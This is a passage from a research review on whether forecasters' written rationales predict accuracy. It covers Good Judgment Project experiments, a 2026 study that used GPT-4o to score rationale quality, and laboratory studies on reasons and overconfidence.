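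If forecasters who write careful rationales tend to be more accurate, an organisation might try to improve its forecasts by judging people on how well they reason. The Good Judgment Project tested this in its fourth year with about 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions over ten months. Everyone in the main experiment first took the same 90-minute course, which taught ten guidelines, such as finding comparison classes, looking for evidence, reviewing past mistakes and considering other perspectives. The researchers then randomly assigned people to three kinds of accountability. Forecasters under outcome accountability were judged only on accuracy. Those under process accountability were judged only on the quality of their forecasting process, and the researchers promised that bad luck on a question could not hurt their scores. A hybrid condition gave equal weight to both.

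Half of the process score came from habits that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years: updating forecasts often, putting links in rationales, clicking on news stories and writing more analytic comments for others to read. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment, about eleven per rationale, rated how useful the rationale was and how insightfully its writer had applied the guidelines. Process accountability therefore directly encouraged forecasters to write what many readers would consider a better justification.

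Process accountability did not produce better forecasts than outcome accountability. The researchers averaged the probabilities within each group and scored the averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Outcome accountability scored 0.14, the hybrid 0.15 and process accountability 0.165. For individuals, the gap between process and outcome accountability was smaller, about 0.01. These two groups did equally well on questions from early in the season, but the people judged on outcomes did better on later ones, probably because they could try different approaches and keep whatever worked.

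The result is more striking because the guidelines seemed to work. In all three groups, people who reported applying more of them were more accurate. Rewarding people for applying them led to fuller rationales but not to more accurate forecasts, even though the two had gone together before. This would make sense if the habits were partly a sign of something else, such as curiosity or time spent on the question, or if people rewarded for following the guidelines applied them where they didn't fit.

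Karvetski and colleagues' data show how weakly the length of rationales was related to accuracy. The fourth-year figures cover people who wrote at least ten rationales of ten words or more. The accuracy score is the number of standard deviations above the average for the same questions.

| Group | Average words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 28 | −0.07 |
| Alone, trained | 46 | 0.01 |
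| Alone, trained, judged on process | 62 | 0.00 |
| Alone, trained, judged on both | 58 | 0.09 |
| Team, trained | 54 | 0.21 |
| Team, trained, judged on process | 73 | 0.18 |
| Team, trained, judged on both | 68 | 0.22 |
| Superforecaster team, trained | 83 | 0.39 |

Judging lone forecasters on process made their rationales a third longer but did not change their accuracy. In teams, it added about 20 words, and accuracy fell slightly. Teams judged on process wrote nearly as much as superforecasters, but their accuracy was less than half as far above average. The table leaves out people who wrote little, so its rows are not a fully randomised comparison, but they are consistent with the randomised result.

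Karvetski and colleagues also estimated the separate contribution of each condition across all four years. Process accountability was associated with 21 more words and an accuracy gain of 0.04, training with 16 more words and a gain of 0.09, and working in a team with about 9 more words and a gain of 0.18. Process accountability thus added the most words and the least accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if longer rationales made forecasts better.

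Raters, however, found rationales from the process and hybrid groups more useful, and they changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of their readings of process-group rationales, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Those changes improved the reader's accuracy 85% of the time, and by about the same amount, whichever group the writer belonged to. Process-group rationales therefore helped readers somewhat more often because they persuaded readers more often. The difference in usefulness ratings almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the rationales and the number of guidelines each writer reported using.

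Still, the raters' average rating of a person's rationales correlated at .27 with that person's accuracy, so the more highly rated of two forecasters was also the more accurate about 59% of the time. Either the raters were responding to more than length, or length was a fair clue to accuracy. The raters were trained forecasters who rated dozens of rationales, and an ordinary reader of one memo would probably do worse.

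### What happened in the teams

Teamwork helped forecasters more than the few extra words they wrote would suggest, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) examines team conversations to find out why. It covers the second and third years of the Good Judgment Project, in which teams of 12 to 15 people, mostly anonymous to one another, discussed each question in an online forum and then entered their own forecasts.

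The superforecaster teams were the most accurate, but this could have been only because the project had chosen their members for accuracy. To test this, Horowitz and colleagues compared people just above and just below the project's 2% cutoff. Their first-year records were nearly the same, and which side they fell on was largely luck, so a large difference in accuracy the next year must have come from the invitation and what came with it. The estimated gain from an invitation was 0.27 standard deviations, a large effect in this field. The estimate doesn't show which part of being on a superforecaster team produced the gain. Members had more information, better colleagues and possibly more motivation, and Horowitz and colleagues say that their design cannot separate better information from better discussion.

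Superforecasters wrote longer first explanations than people in other teams and were much more likely to return to a question after their first comment. More of their members also took part. In ordinary teams, one person often dominated, and on about half of the questions the most talkative member posted at least eight times as often as the team's average. In superforecaster teams, the ratio was usually between three and six. Across all the teams, those in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for training and superforecaster status, though the benefit levelled off once about 40% of members were commenting.

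Horowitz and colleagues also used software to sort the words of the comments into 45 topics. One topic consisted of replies to teammates, with words such as "thank", "team" and "follow". Two others were analytical, one about finding and sharing information and one about probabilities, thresholds and assumptions. In superforecaster teams, forecasts were more accurate when the explanation combined replies to teammates with analysis. Neither was linked to better accuracy alone, and the probability vocabulary alone went with slightly worse forecasts. The evidence for the combination is modest, since one of the two results falls just short of statistical significance and the pattern did not appear in ordinary teams. But it fits the results on dialectical complexity, because working through a teammate's disagreement means dealing with an opposing argument that someone writing alone would have to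 think of. Karvetski and colleagues found that, among rationales of the same length, teamwork raised dialectical complexity more than elaborative complexity.

Horowitz and colleagues found no meaningful difference in readability between superforecaster teams and the others. Forecasting skill therefore probably does not require the harder prose that Zong and colleagues saw among good forecasters on the public site.

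### Using rationales to combine forecasts

Even a weak signal in the text could help someone combining hundreds of forecasts. Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, tested this with 96,664 forecasts from Good Judgment Open. For each day a question was open, each method predicted a yes or no answer from the previous ten days' forecasts. Across the 88 test questions, a vote that weighted each forecast by its stated probability was right on 78.0% of days. A neural network given only the probabilities was right on 78.8%. Adding the rationales raised this to 80.8%, and also adding the wording of the question raised it to 81.3%.

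The improvement came early in the period a question was open. In the last quarter of that period, when more evidence had come in, the simple vote was right on 88.2% of days and the full network on 84.7%. Kotamraju and Blanco sorted the questions by difficulty and found the largest gain in the hardest quarter. The network was right 64% of the time on those questions and the simple vote 29%, but the network did worse than the simple vote on the easier three-quarters. However, they defined a hard question as one that the simple votes got wrong, so a simple vote was bound to do badly on them, and nobody can know in advance which questions those will be.

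They then read 400 rationales by hand, all from days when the network had failed. Of the rationales for wrong forecasts, 78% had fewer than 20 tokens, compared with 65% of those for correct forecasts. The rationales for wrong forecasts were also more likely to lack any logical argument (62.5% against 47.5%) and almost twice as likely to refer to earlier forecasts, as in "Returning to initial forecast". One user, asked whether Google's program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, wrote only "Software isn't good enough yet." AlphaGo won four games out of five. A very short rationale is a mild warning sign, but nearly two-thirds of the correct forecasts in this sample also had one.

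## The 2026 study that scored 55,000 rationales for quality of reasoning

Software that counts words can find "however" in a rationale, but it cannot tell whether the point that follows is good. A language model can at least respond to the meaning of the text. In June 2026, Karvetski and colleagues reported using one to grade the reasoning in 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, then comparing the grades with the forecasters' accuracy.

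### How the scoring worked

The project's archive holds 424,764 rationales, many of which contain no reasoning. The stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which forecasters could pick from a menu, appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues dropped every rationale under ten words and every question with more than two possible answers. They also kept only each person's first rationale on a question, because later ones often add only that time has passed.

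Next they defined sixty reasoning patterns in plain English, called Explanation Quality Markers, drawing on psychological research and the project's training materials. For example, a rationale shows the "Gut Based" pattern if its writer relies on instinct and cites no evidence, and the "Timing" pattern if the writer considers how long the question has left to run. The researchers predicted whether each pattern would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. They registered the plan publicly before scoring the full sample, so they could not adjust their predictions to fit the results.

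GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored the rationales. The prompt for each rationale contained all sixty definitions and instructions to score each pattern 0 if there was no sign of it, 1 if the evidence was incomplete or mixed, and 2 if the evidence was clear. The scoring cost about $400 in total.

The example prompt in the paper concerns whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, one forecaster put the chance at 2%, and the talks did not resume. In a two-sentence rationale, the forecaster wrote that time was running out, that the United States still wanted nuclear weapons on the agenda, and that Kim Jong Un had not signalled any willingness to discuss them.

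Karvetski and colleagues do not give the scores for this answer, but their definitions suggest some of them. The answer should earn a 2 for Timing, and probably a 2 for the match between the forecast and the reasoning, since every reason counts against the talks and the forecast is only 2%. Its reasons are all on one side, so it should score for elaborative reasoning and get a 0 for dialectical reasoning. The writer never mentions how often stalled talks had restarted in the past, so the answer also takes the inside view, which the researchers expected to go with worse accuracy.

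The forecast earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If the crowd's median had been 5%, the crowd would have scored 0.0025, and the forecaster would have beaten it by only 0.0021. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, even a forecaster with an excellent rationale cannot beat the crowd by much.

Ten of the sixty patterns appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, so the researchers dropped them. They combined the other fifty into one number using LASSO, a form of regression that weights each pattern and sets the weight to zero when the pattern adds little to the prediction. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions, used them to score the rationales on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a score. So for single forecasts, no rationale's score depended on the outcome of its own question.

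### How well the score predicted accuracy

The correlations given earlier, .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters over a season, are for this combined score. Karvetski and colleagues combined the older text-analysis tools in the same way and got .06 and .39. Thirty-six of the individual patterns were clearly related to forecasters' accuracy, 34 of them in the expected direction. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy (r = .12).

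An organisation usually has other information about its forecasters, so the researchers also compared the score with that. They fitted the weights on one season, applied them to the next, and averaged the results over three pairs of seasons.

| What the organisation knows | Correlation with accuracy of a single forecast | Correlation with accuracy of a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | .13 | .70 |
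| Size of the forecaster's updates (smaller is better) | .13 | .57 |
| Reasoning score | .16 | .55 |
| Number of forecasts per question | .09 | .52 |
| Older text-analysis tools | .05 | .43 |
| Word count | .03 | .30 |

A track record is clearly the best guide to a person's accuracy. By the conversion used earlier, a correlation of .70 means that the forecaster with the better record is the more accurate of two about 75% of the time, and .55 means about 68%. For a single forecast, the reasoning score predicts accuracy slightly better than the track record does, but a reader who used it to choose between two forecasts would be right only about 55% of the time.

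The correlations for forecasters are higher than they would be on accuracy alone. In this test, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered, so accurate people scored higher if they answered more. The researchers also included the number of questions answered when they fitted the reasoning score for forecasters. The .55 correlation therefore partly reflects how active people were, as well as how well they reasoned.

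The reasoning score has the practical advantage of needing only one written explanation, which is often all the reader of a memo has. A track record takes weeks or months to build up, and update sizes can be measured only if a person forecasts the same question more than once.

### Better at finding weak forecasts than strong ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by reasoning score. On average, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points. A forecaster would do that much worse by saying about 47% when the crowd said 30% and the event didn't happen. The third-lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.04. After that, accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

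The pattern was similar for people, although higher scores were still associated with somewhat better accuracy further up the scale. Accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations across the lowest three groups of forecasters, 0.12 across the middle three and 0.08 across the top three.

This limits how the score can be used to improve a group forecast. The study tested whether combining only the ten or twenty best-looking of the first thirty forecasts on each question would beat combining all thirty. Choosing people by their past accuracy or their average reasoning quality over the season helped. Choosing individual forecasts by the quality of the attached rationale made little difference, especially when the forecasts were combined by taking the median. Outliers already have little influence on the median, so removing the weakest forecasts changes it very little.

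If the same is true of memos, a reader has good reason to discount the one with the worst reasoning, but much less reason to prefer the best memo to a decent one.

### Which patterns went with accuracy

The table shows the weights of some patterns. Each weight is the expected change in accuracy when a rationale, or a person's average rationale, scores one standard deviation higher on that pattern and the same on the others. The two columns use different units, so their weights are not comparable.

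| Pattern | Weight for a single forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability matches the reasoning | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Calls the outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Agrees with a teammate's point | +0.003 | +0.025 |
| Takes account of the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Uses past data or base rates | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Weighs opposing points (dialectical) | 0 | 0 |
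| Piles up points on one side (elaborative) | −0.001 | 0 |
| Explains what is driving events | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Looks only for evidence on the favoured side | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Expresses extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |

Consistency between a rationale's wording and its probability has the largest positive weight. Someone who writes that an event is very unlikely and then enters 60% has either made a mistake or not thought the question through. A reader can easily check for consistency without knowing anything about the subject.

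Some of the weights are hard to interpret individually. Calling an outcome impossible has a positive weight and extreme confidence has a negative one, yet a sentence such as "this cannot happen" fits both definitions. The regression may be separating forecasters who were sure about nearly impossible events from those who were sure about open questions, but the paper does not test this. The table is therefore not evidence that forecasters should call more outcomes impossible.

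Dialectical reasoning has no weight in either column, although it was among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy in the 2022 study. The two results may not conflict, because LASSO also sets a weight to zero when other patterns carry the same information. A writer who looks at both sides is unlikely to oversimplify or to pick only favourable evidence, and both of those patterns have sizeable negative weights. In the combined score the researchers built from the older tools, dialectical complexity had a small positive weight for forecasters, the comparison-class program had by far the largest, and elaborative complexity had none.

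Causal reasoning, which explains what is driving events, appeared in 77% of the rationales but didn't help accuracy. Only 19% used past data or statistics. The researchers had expected causal reasoning to make no difference, and it had a small negative weight in the regression. But none of the patterns they classed as analytical, which include causal explanation, analogies, scenarios and statistics, was negatively correlated with accuracy on its own.

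Appeals to authority and citations had no weight at all in the LASSO scores. The researchers also ran an ordinary regression, which keeps every pattern, and there the results for sources were mixed:

| Use of sources | Weight for a single forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cites easily found news or data | +0.006 | +0.034 |
| Relies on an expert or authority | +0.002 | +0.009 |
| Cites news or data that takes skill to find | 0.000 | −0.010 |
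| Accepts a source without questioning it | −0.008 | −0.028 |

Many rationales presumably do both the first and last of these, by linking to a news report and taking it as true, and the two weights roughly cancel. Digging out obscure sources didn't help. The researchers also had a pattern for assessing a source's reliability, but it was one of the ten they dropped, because fewer than 1% of rationales did this. The study therefore can't show whether careful handling of sources improves forecasts.

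### Length and the ratings that people gave

The length of a rationale was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the forecast attached to it. Karvetski and colleagues measured length by the square root of the word count, which limits the influence of a few very long texts, and its correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts was below .01 in absolute value. Across forecasters over a season, the correlation was .24, so people who habitually write more are somewhat better forecasters.

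In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, people who had already forecast a question rated the usefulness of others' rationales for it on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings, with an average of about eleven ratings each. These rationales averaged 133 words, more than twice the length of those in the main sample, but the forecasts behind them were no more accurate.

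Rationale length correlated with the average rating at .62, so the longer of two rationales got the higher rating about 71% of the time. The ratings correlated with forecast accuracy at only .07, so the better-rated of two forecasts was more accurate about 52% of the time. The reasoning score correlated with accuracy at .23 on the same rationales.

The raters tended to give higher ratings to rationales with facts, concrete detail and attention to timing, and lower ratings to vague or oversimplified ones, which fits the accuracy results. But they gave the wrong weight to some features. In a regression on all the patterns plus length, length had the largest weight in predicting ratings and a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight in predicting accuracy, but almost none in predicting ratings. Elaborative reasoning slightly raised ratings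 but did nothing for accuracy.

Individual raters often disagreed, and the correlation between two raters' scores averaged only .33. But the study used average scores, and the standard formula for combining ratings gives an average of eleven ratings a reliability of about .84. Disagreement among raters therefore can't explain the weak link between scores and accuracy. The group's average judgment of what makes a rationale good was fairly stable, but it had little to do with whether the forecast was right.

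Raters were better at judging forecasters than at judging single rationales. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, the average rating correlated at .40 with accuracy, compared with .50 for the reasoning score, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation for ratings fell to .26 among everyone with at least one rated rationale, close to the .27 from the project's experiment on accountability. A reader who sees many rationales from the same person can therefore form a reasonable opinion of that person's accuracy, even though each rationale reveals little.

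These results don't show how well the raters could have picked out accurate forecasts, because the project asked them how useful a rationale was. A long rationale full of facts and links may be very useful to another forecaster, even one who draws a different conclusion from the same facts.

### The 2025 replication

The original questions date from 2011 to 2015, and GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so the model could have learned how the questions turned out and given better scores to rationales that argued for what happened. To rule this out, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights, without refitting them, to a different experiment whose questions closed in the summer of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that experiment to study teamwork, but Karvetski and colleagues used only the forecasts people made before they saw anyone else's.

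This was a demanding test because almost everything about the forecasts had changed. Participants forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events. For each quantity, they gave a middle estimate, a low estimate that they thought the true value had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. The researchers ranked each forecast against the others on the same question. Participants also rated how much the rationales helped them update their own forecasts. After the same kind of filtering, 42,809 rationales remained.

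| | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score, 2025 | .16 | .46 |
| Human ratings, 2025 | .19 | .33 |
| Reasoning score, original tournament | .19 | .51 |
| Human ratings, original tournament | .07 | .40 |

The reasoning score lost only a little accuracy, so memorised outcomes probably don't explain the main result. The human ratings improved a great deal on single forecasts and did slightly better than the reasoning score. They also remained informative across the whole range, while the reasoning score was again informative mainly at the bottom.

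Length was still the feature most closely related to the human ratings, at .53, so the ratings didn't improve because raters ignored it. Karvetski and colleagues conclude only that the comparison depends on the setting. One possible reason for the improvement is the new measure of accuracy. In the original tournament, a few confident misses counted far more than ordinary errors, and the raters paid little attention to extreme confidence. Ranking the forecasts limits how much a single miss can count, so overlooking overconfidence would do less harm to the raters' results. Another possible reason is the question put to the raters. Asking what would help you change your own number may draw more attention to the substance than asking how well a text follows guidelines.

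Whatever the cause, the .07 from the original tournament is not a fixed measure of how badly people judge rationales. The whole range from .07 to .19 is a better rule of thumb, and it means picking the better of two forecasts between 52% and 56% of the time.

### The probability in the prompt

GPT-4o's prompt included the forecaster's probability, which the human raters in the original tournament never saw, so the comparison between the model and the raters was not like for like. The pattern with the largest weight, the match between the reasoning and the stated probability, can't be scored without that number. The opposite pattern, a mismatch, had a weight of −0.031 for forecasters and can't be scored without it either. The older text tools had the same disadvantage as the raters because they worked from the words alone.

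It isn't clear how much of the model's lead comes from seeing the probability. Karvetski and colleagues tried six variations of the prompt, such as shuffling the order of the patterns and dropping the request for a summary, but none left out the probability. A version without it would show how much of the .19 comes from the quality of the written reasoning. Until someone runs that test, the score is best read as a grade of the forecast and its rationale together. That is still useful to measure, because a decision-maker with a memo normally has both.

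Scores for the match patterns also depend heavily on the prompt. In a check on 500 rationales, the researchers asked GPT-4o about each pattern separately instead of all sixty together. Asked only about mismatches, the model marked 497 of the 500 as clear cases, which can't be right. The full list seems to give the model something to compare each definition with, so grading memos with a single definition copied from the list could produce very misleading scores. When GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both used the full list, their scores correlated at .65. Repeating the main analysis with Gemini's scores gave correlations of .15 for single forecasts and .54 for forecasters, so the overall finding does not depend on one model.

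### Does better reasoning cause better forecasts?

The evidence so far is correlational, so it can't separate the effect of good reasoning from the skill of the people who reason well. The researchers say that a proper test would involve training forecasters in particular techniques and measuring both their reasoning and their accuracy.

The Good Judgment Project had already done something similar by randomly assigning some forecasters to a course in probability. The course taught them to find comparison classes, average several estimates, extrapolate from past data and avoid common errors. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took the course with 199 who didn't, and scored the rationales of both groups.

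The course led forecasters to write longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29 for the others. It also raised their scores on five patterns: using statistics, combining statistics with causes, using recommended forecasting methods, citing easily found news, and relying on facts. These gains remained after the researchers adjusted for the extra length.

Accuracy did not change. Averaged over the three seasons, the trained group was 0.12 standard deviations below the average forecaster and the untrained group was 0.13 below. In the first season the trained group looked about a third of a standard deviation better, but that difference could be chance and it disappeared in later seasons.

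The course improved the patterns it taught, but these counted little or not at all toward the reasoning score. It had no reliable effect on overconfidence, oversimplification or how well people's words matched their numbers. The training therefore made people's rationales look more rigorous without reliably changing the features associated with accuracy.

With about 200 people in each group, the comparison could easily miss a small effect. The data fit a true gain or loss of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, so they are consistent with the modest benefit from training found in the project's larger analyses. But people who learn to write more analytical rationales evidently do not become much better forecasters as a result. The accountability experiment in the same tournament also suggested this.

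### What a rationale is worth apart from accuracy

Some forecasters think that judging rationales by accuracy misses much of their value. *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* argues that the facts, reasons and models behind a forecast are often more valuable than the probability. A reader who gets only "30%" can't check the sources, change an assumption or find out why someone else said 60%. Even a poor quantitative model lets the reader do all three. The post suggests that forecasters who disagree should write up a shared view, so that readers see the result of the argument without having to follow both sides.

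The author of the post co-founded FutureSearch, which sells forecasts with explanations, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Others have since taken up the idea. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, a paper from the same company, that accuracy leaderboards give little insight into why some forecasters do better than others. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a web page where readers can search AI systems' probabilities together with the reasoning behind them.

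Some people who study or advise decision-makers voiced support in the comments on *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*. One commenter says that managers rarely plug probabilities into calculations and mostly want to understand a situation and its uncertainties. The commenter also cites Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister during the Covid-19 pandemic, who said that a general explanation of what was going on was more useful than forecasts. An official who knows how a virus spreads can work out what might slow it down, but can't learn that from a forecast of next month's cases.

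Another commenter, who works for FutureSearch, points out that explanations help readers combine forecasts. Suppose several advisers each tell a president there is a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain building. If they all relied on the same informant, 70% is still the best estimate, but if each has separate evidence, the combined chance should be higher. Starting from even odds, three independent pieces of evidence that would each raise the chance to 70% would together raise it to about 93%. The president can only tell which case applies by learning where the numbers came from.

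The doubts in the comments are mostly about whether rationales are worth the time they take to write and whether people need them to trust a forecast. People use weather forecasts without reading the calculations because the forecasts have a good record. A bare probability can also be useful when it moves sharply, or when two people's numbers differ and they need to find out why. The post's author replies that election forecasts are less useful than they look, since people generally prepare for every outcome, and a campaign deciding where to advertise needs to know why voters behave as they do. The author also says that senior officials often glance at a chart of a forecaster's calibration, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

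One sceptic worries that some people want explanations because they distrust the numbers, and that AI-written rationales may not remove that distrust. People who now suspect forecasters of making up numbers may start to suspect the AI of making up reasons. Karvetski and colleagues' results raise the further concern that, if readers reward length and software can easily produce explanations of any length, a long explanation will become an even poorer sign of careful thought about the question.

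A later commenter argues that people who ask for a rationale mostly want to know whether the forecaster worked backwards from a conclusion, and that more words do not settle this. The commenter would check whether the evidence established or only suggested each claim the forecast depends on. Two rationales of the same length can differ greatly on that test. The commenter works in drug development, where results arrive within a year or two, and recommends that reviewers record their judgment of a rationale before the outcome is known, so that they don't mistake a lucky guess for sound reasoning in hindsight.

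## Experiments on giving reasons, adding detail, and confidence

Forecasters in tournaments mostly decide how much to write, so it is hard to tell from their rationales whether the writing changed the forecast. In laboratory experiments, researchers can test this directly by giving everyone the same questions, asking only some people for reasons or extra detail, and comparing the answers. The questions are usually simpler than those in tournaments. Many experiments use trivia or ball games, which have clear results and plenty of knowledgeable fans.

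### Reasons for and reasons against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they settle on an answer and then think mainly of evidence that supports it. They gave 73 volunteers in Oregon general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, the volunteers chose an answer and stated a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For the next ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason, which took about three minutes per question. Sixty-eight volunteers gave usable answers.

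| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the gap between them) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

When the volunteers didn't list reasons, their Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% every time. Listing reasons cut their overconfidence by more than two-thirds. The drop in overconfidence and the improvement in Brier score were statistically significant, but the rise in correct answers could have been due to chance.

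To find out which reasons had caused the effect, Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200 people. For 30 questions, everyone chose an answer and stated a probability. For another 30, they also wrote one or two reasons before stating the probability. One group wrote a reason supporting the chosen answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table gives each group's overconfidence and its calibration error, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the answers were right, with zero being perfect.

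| Reasons required | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One contradicting | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, probably because people already have one in mind when they choose an answer. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, the only statistically significant change in the experiment.

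There is little evidence that "only reasons against help", as later writers often summarise the result. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason. The researchers compared each group only with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups. The experiment shows more clearly that writing only a supporting reason does not improve calibration.

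Some people also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Eleven of the 66 people in the contradicting group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, despite the instructions. In the first experiment, where everyone had to look for reasons on both sides, Koriat and colleagues found that confidence followed the strength of the first reason people listed for their chosen answer (r = .66) but had no relation to the strength of the first reason they listed against it (r = −.02). Listing objections apparently made people more cautious in general, but no more so when the objections were stronger. A reader therefore can't assume that the probability in a memo reflects the counterarguments it lists.

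Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the benefit. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite two such attempts, by Fischhoff and MacGregor in 1982 and by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka in 1992. They also describe rival explanations of overconfidence, in which researchers may pick unusually tricky questions, or people may judge their own knowledge correctly but make random errors in turning it into a number. If those explanations fully accounted for overconfidence, searching for counterarguments would have no bias to correct.

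Sieck and colleagues tested the idea of one-sided thinking without asking for written reasons. After choosing an answer, people saw the question again with only one of the options and judged how likely it was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Then they did the same for the other option. Someone who is 90% sure of Rome might give India 30% when asked about it alone. These add up to 120%, and scaling them to total 100% lowers Rome to 75%. In two experiments, judging the options separately reduced both confidence and overconfidence. This supports Koriat and colleagues' explanation, even if their remedy is unreliable.

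### Do reasons make the prediction worse?

People may simply know the answer to a trivia question, but in forecasting, analysis can also change the prediction. Halberstadt and Levine (1999), described by Tom Adams in the statistics magazine Significance, tested this on self-described basketball experts, using the eight games of one round of the American college championship in 1995 and again in 1996. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for its prediction. The other had to go with its gut feeling and avoid analysis. The group that gave reasons picked 65.2% of the winners, and the intuitive group picked 70.4%. Both would have done better by picking the betting market's favourites, which won 78.1% of the time.

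Halberstadt and Levine suggested that looking for reasons brings particular facts to mind, such as an injury or a star player's form, and leads people to neglect the base rate, here the teams' past results. Adams cites a study by Tina Kiesler and colleagues that fits this explanation. In it, the people who knew most about basketball were the worst at picking winners, and their reasons relied more on specific knowledge than on how the teams had usually done.

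The size of the gap depends heavily on which games the experiment used. If each group spread its upset picks evenly across the games, the percentages imply that the intuitive group chose the favourite about 86% of the time and the other group about 77%. That difference produced a 5.2-point gap because favourites won so often. If favourites had won only 58% of the games, the same difference in picks would have produced a gap of about 1.5 points. With only 16 games, a few surprising results could have changed the gap considerably.

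The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis argued that experts predict best when something distracts them from thinking about the problem. In a football experiment described by the British Psychological Society, distracted experts were right about 60% of the time, against about 50% for those who thought their predictions through. However, Kelly (2015) notes in a University of Pennsylvania doctoral dissertation, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, that a recent meta-analysis had challenged the supposed advantage of unconscious thought.

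The closest test of Halberstadt and Levine's result also failed to support it. Langbehn's (2023) master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, reports five experiments comparing gut feeling with reasoned analysis. Neither method produced more accurate forecasts, gut feeling did not make people more confident, and differences between individuals did not predict who would be accurate. Langbehn concludes that the choice between the two is unlikely to matter in sports. Five experiments that found no effect count for more than one result based on 16 games, so the claim that giving reasons makes people worse at picking winners now looks weak. These experiments don't support the claim that it makes them better either.

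### Expecting to explain yourself

People may reason differently if they know that someone will question them. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave people a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality test and asked them to predict the stranger's answers to other items. Participants who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions of the stranger, predicted more accurately, and had more realistic confidence than those who did not expect to justify them. Participants who learned this only after reading the answers did not get the same benefit.

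The timing suggests that accountability works by changing how people take in the evidence. Someone who expects a sceptical listener may notice that the stranger is sociable in one answer and shy in another, whereas someone who has formed an impression only has to defend it. If so, making analysts write long memos about conclusions they have already reached would do little good. But Koriat and colleagues asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing one, and this didn't improve calibration, which is a reason for caution about timing. They point out that people may have chosen silently before they started writing.

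Later experiments found no gain in accuracy. Ruscio (2000) had 112 people make clinical predictions, the kind a psychologist makes about a patient. Accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) taught people to estimate a quantity from several clues and then made them justify their estimates on randomly chosen trials. They expected this to reduce accuracy in a task that relied on remembering earlier cases and improve it in one that required weighing the clues. In both experiments, people were equally accurate whether or not they had to justify an estimate, and they appeared to reach it in the same way. These tasks differ too much from Tetlock and Kim's for a strict comparison, but the effect on confidence has more support than the effect on accuracy. This is consistent with the Good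 Judgment Project's finding that judging forecasters on their process led to longer rationales but no better forecasts.

### More information, more confidence

A forecaster can also make a justification more elaborate by reading more before writing it. In the classic experiment, *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including practising clinical psychologists, a case file on a real young man. Its four parts covered his present situation, childhood, education, and later life. After each part, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his attitudes and behaviour, each with five options, and rated their confidence.

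| | After the first part | After the fourth part |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 26% | 28% |
| Average confidence | 33% | 53% |

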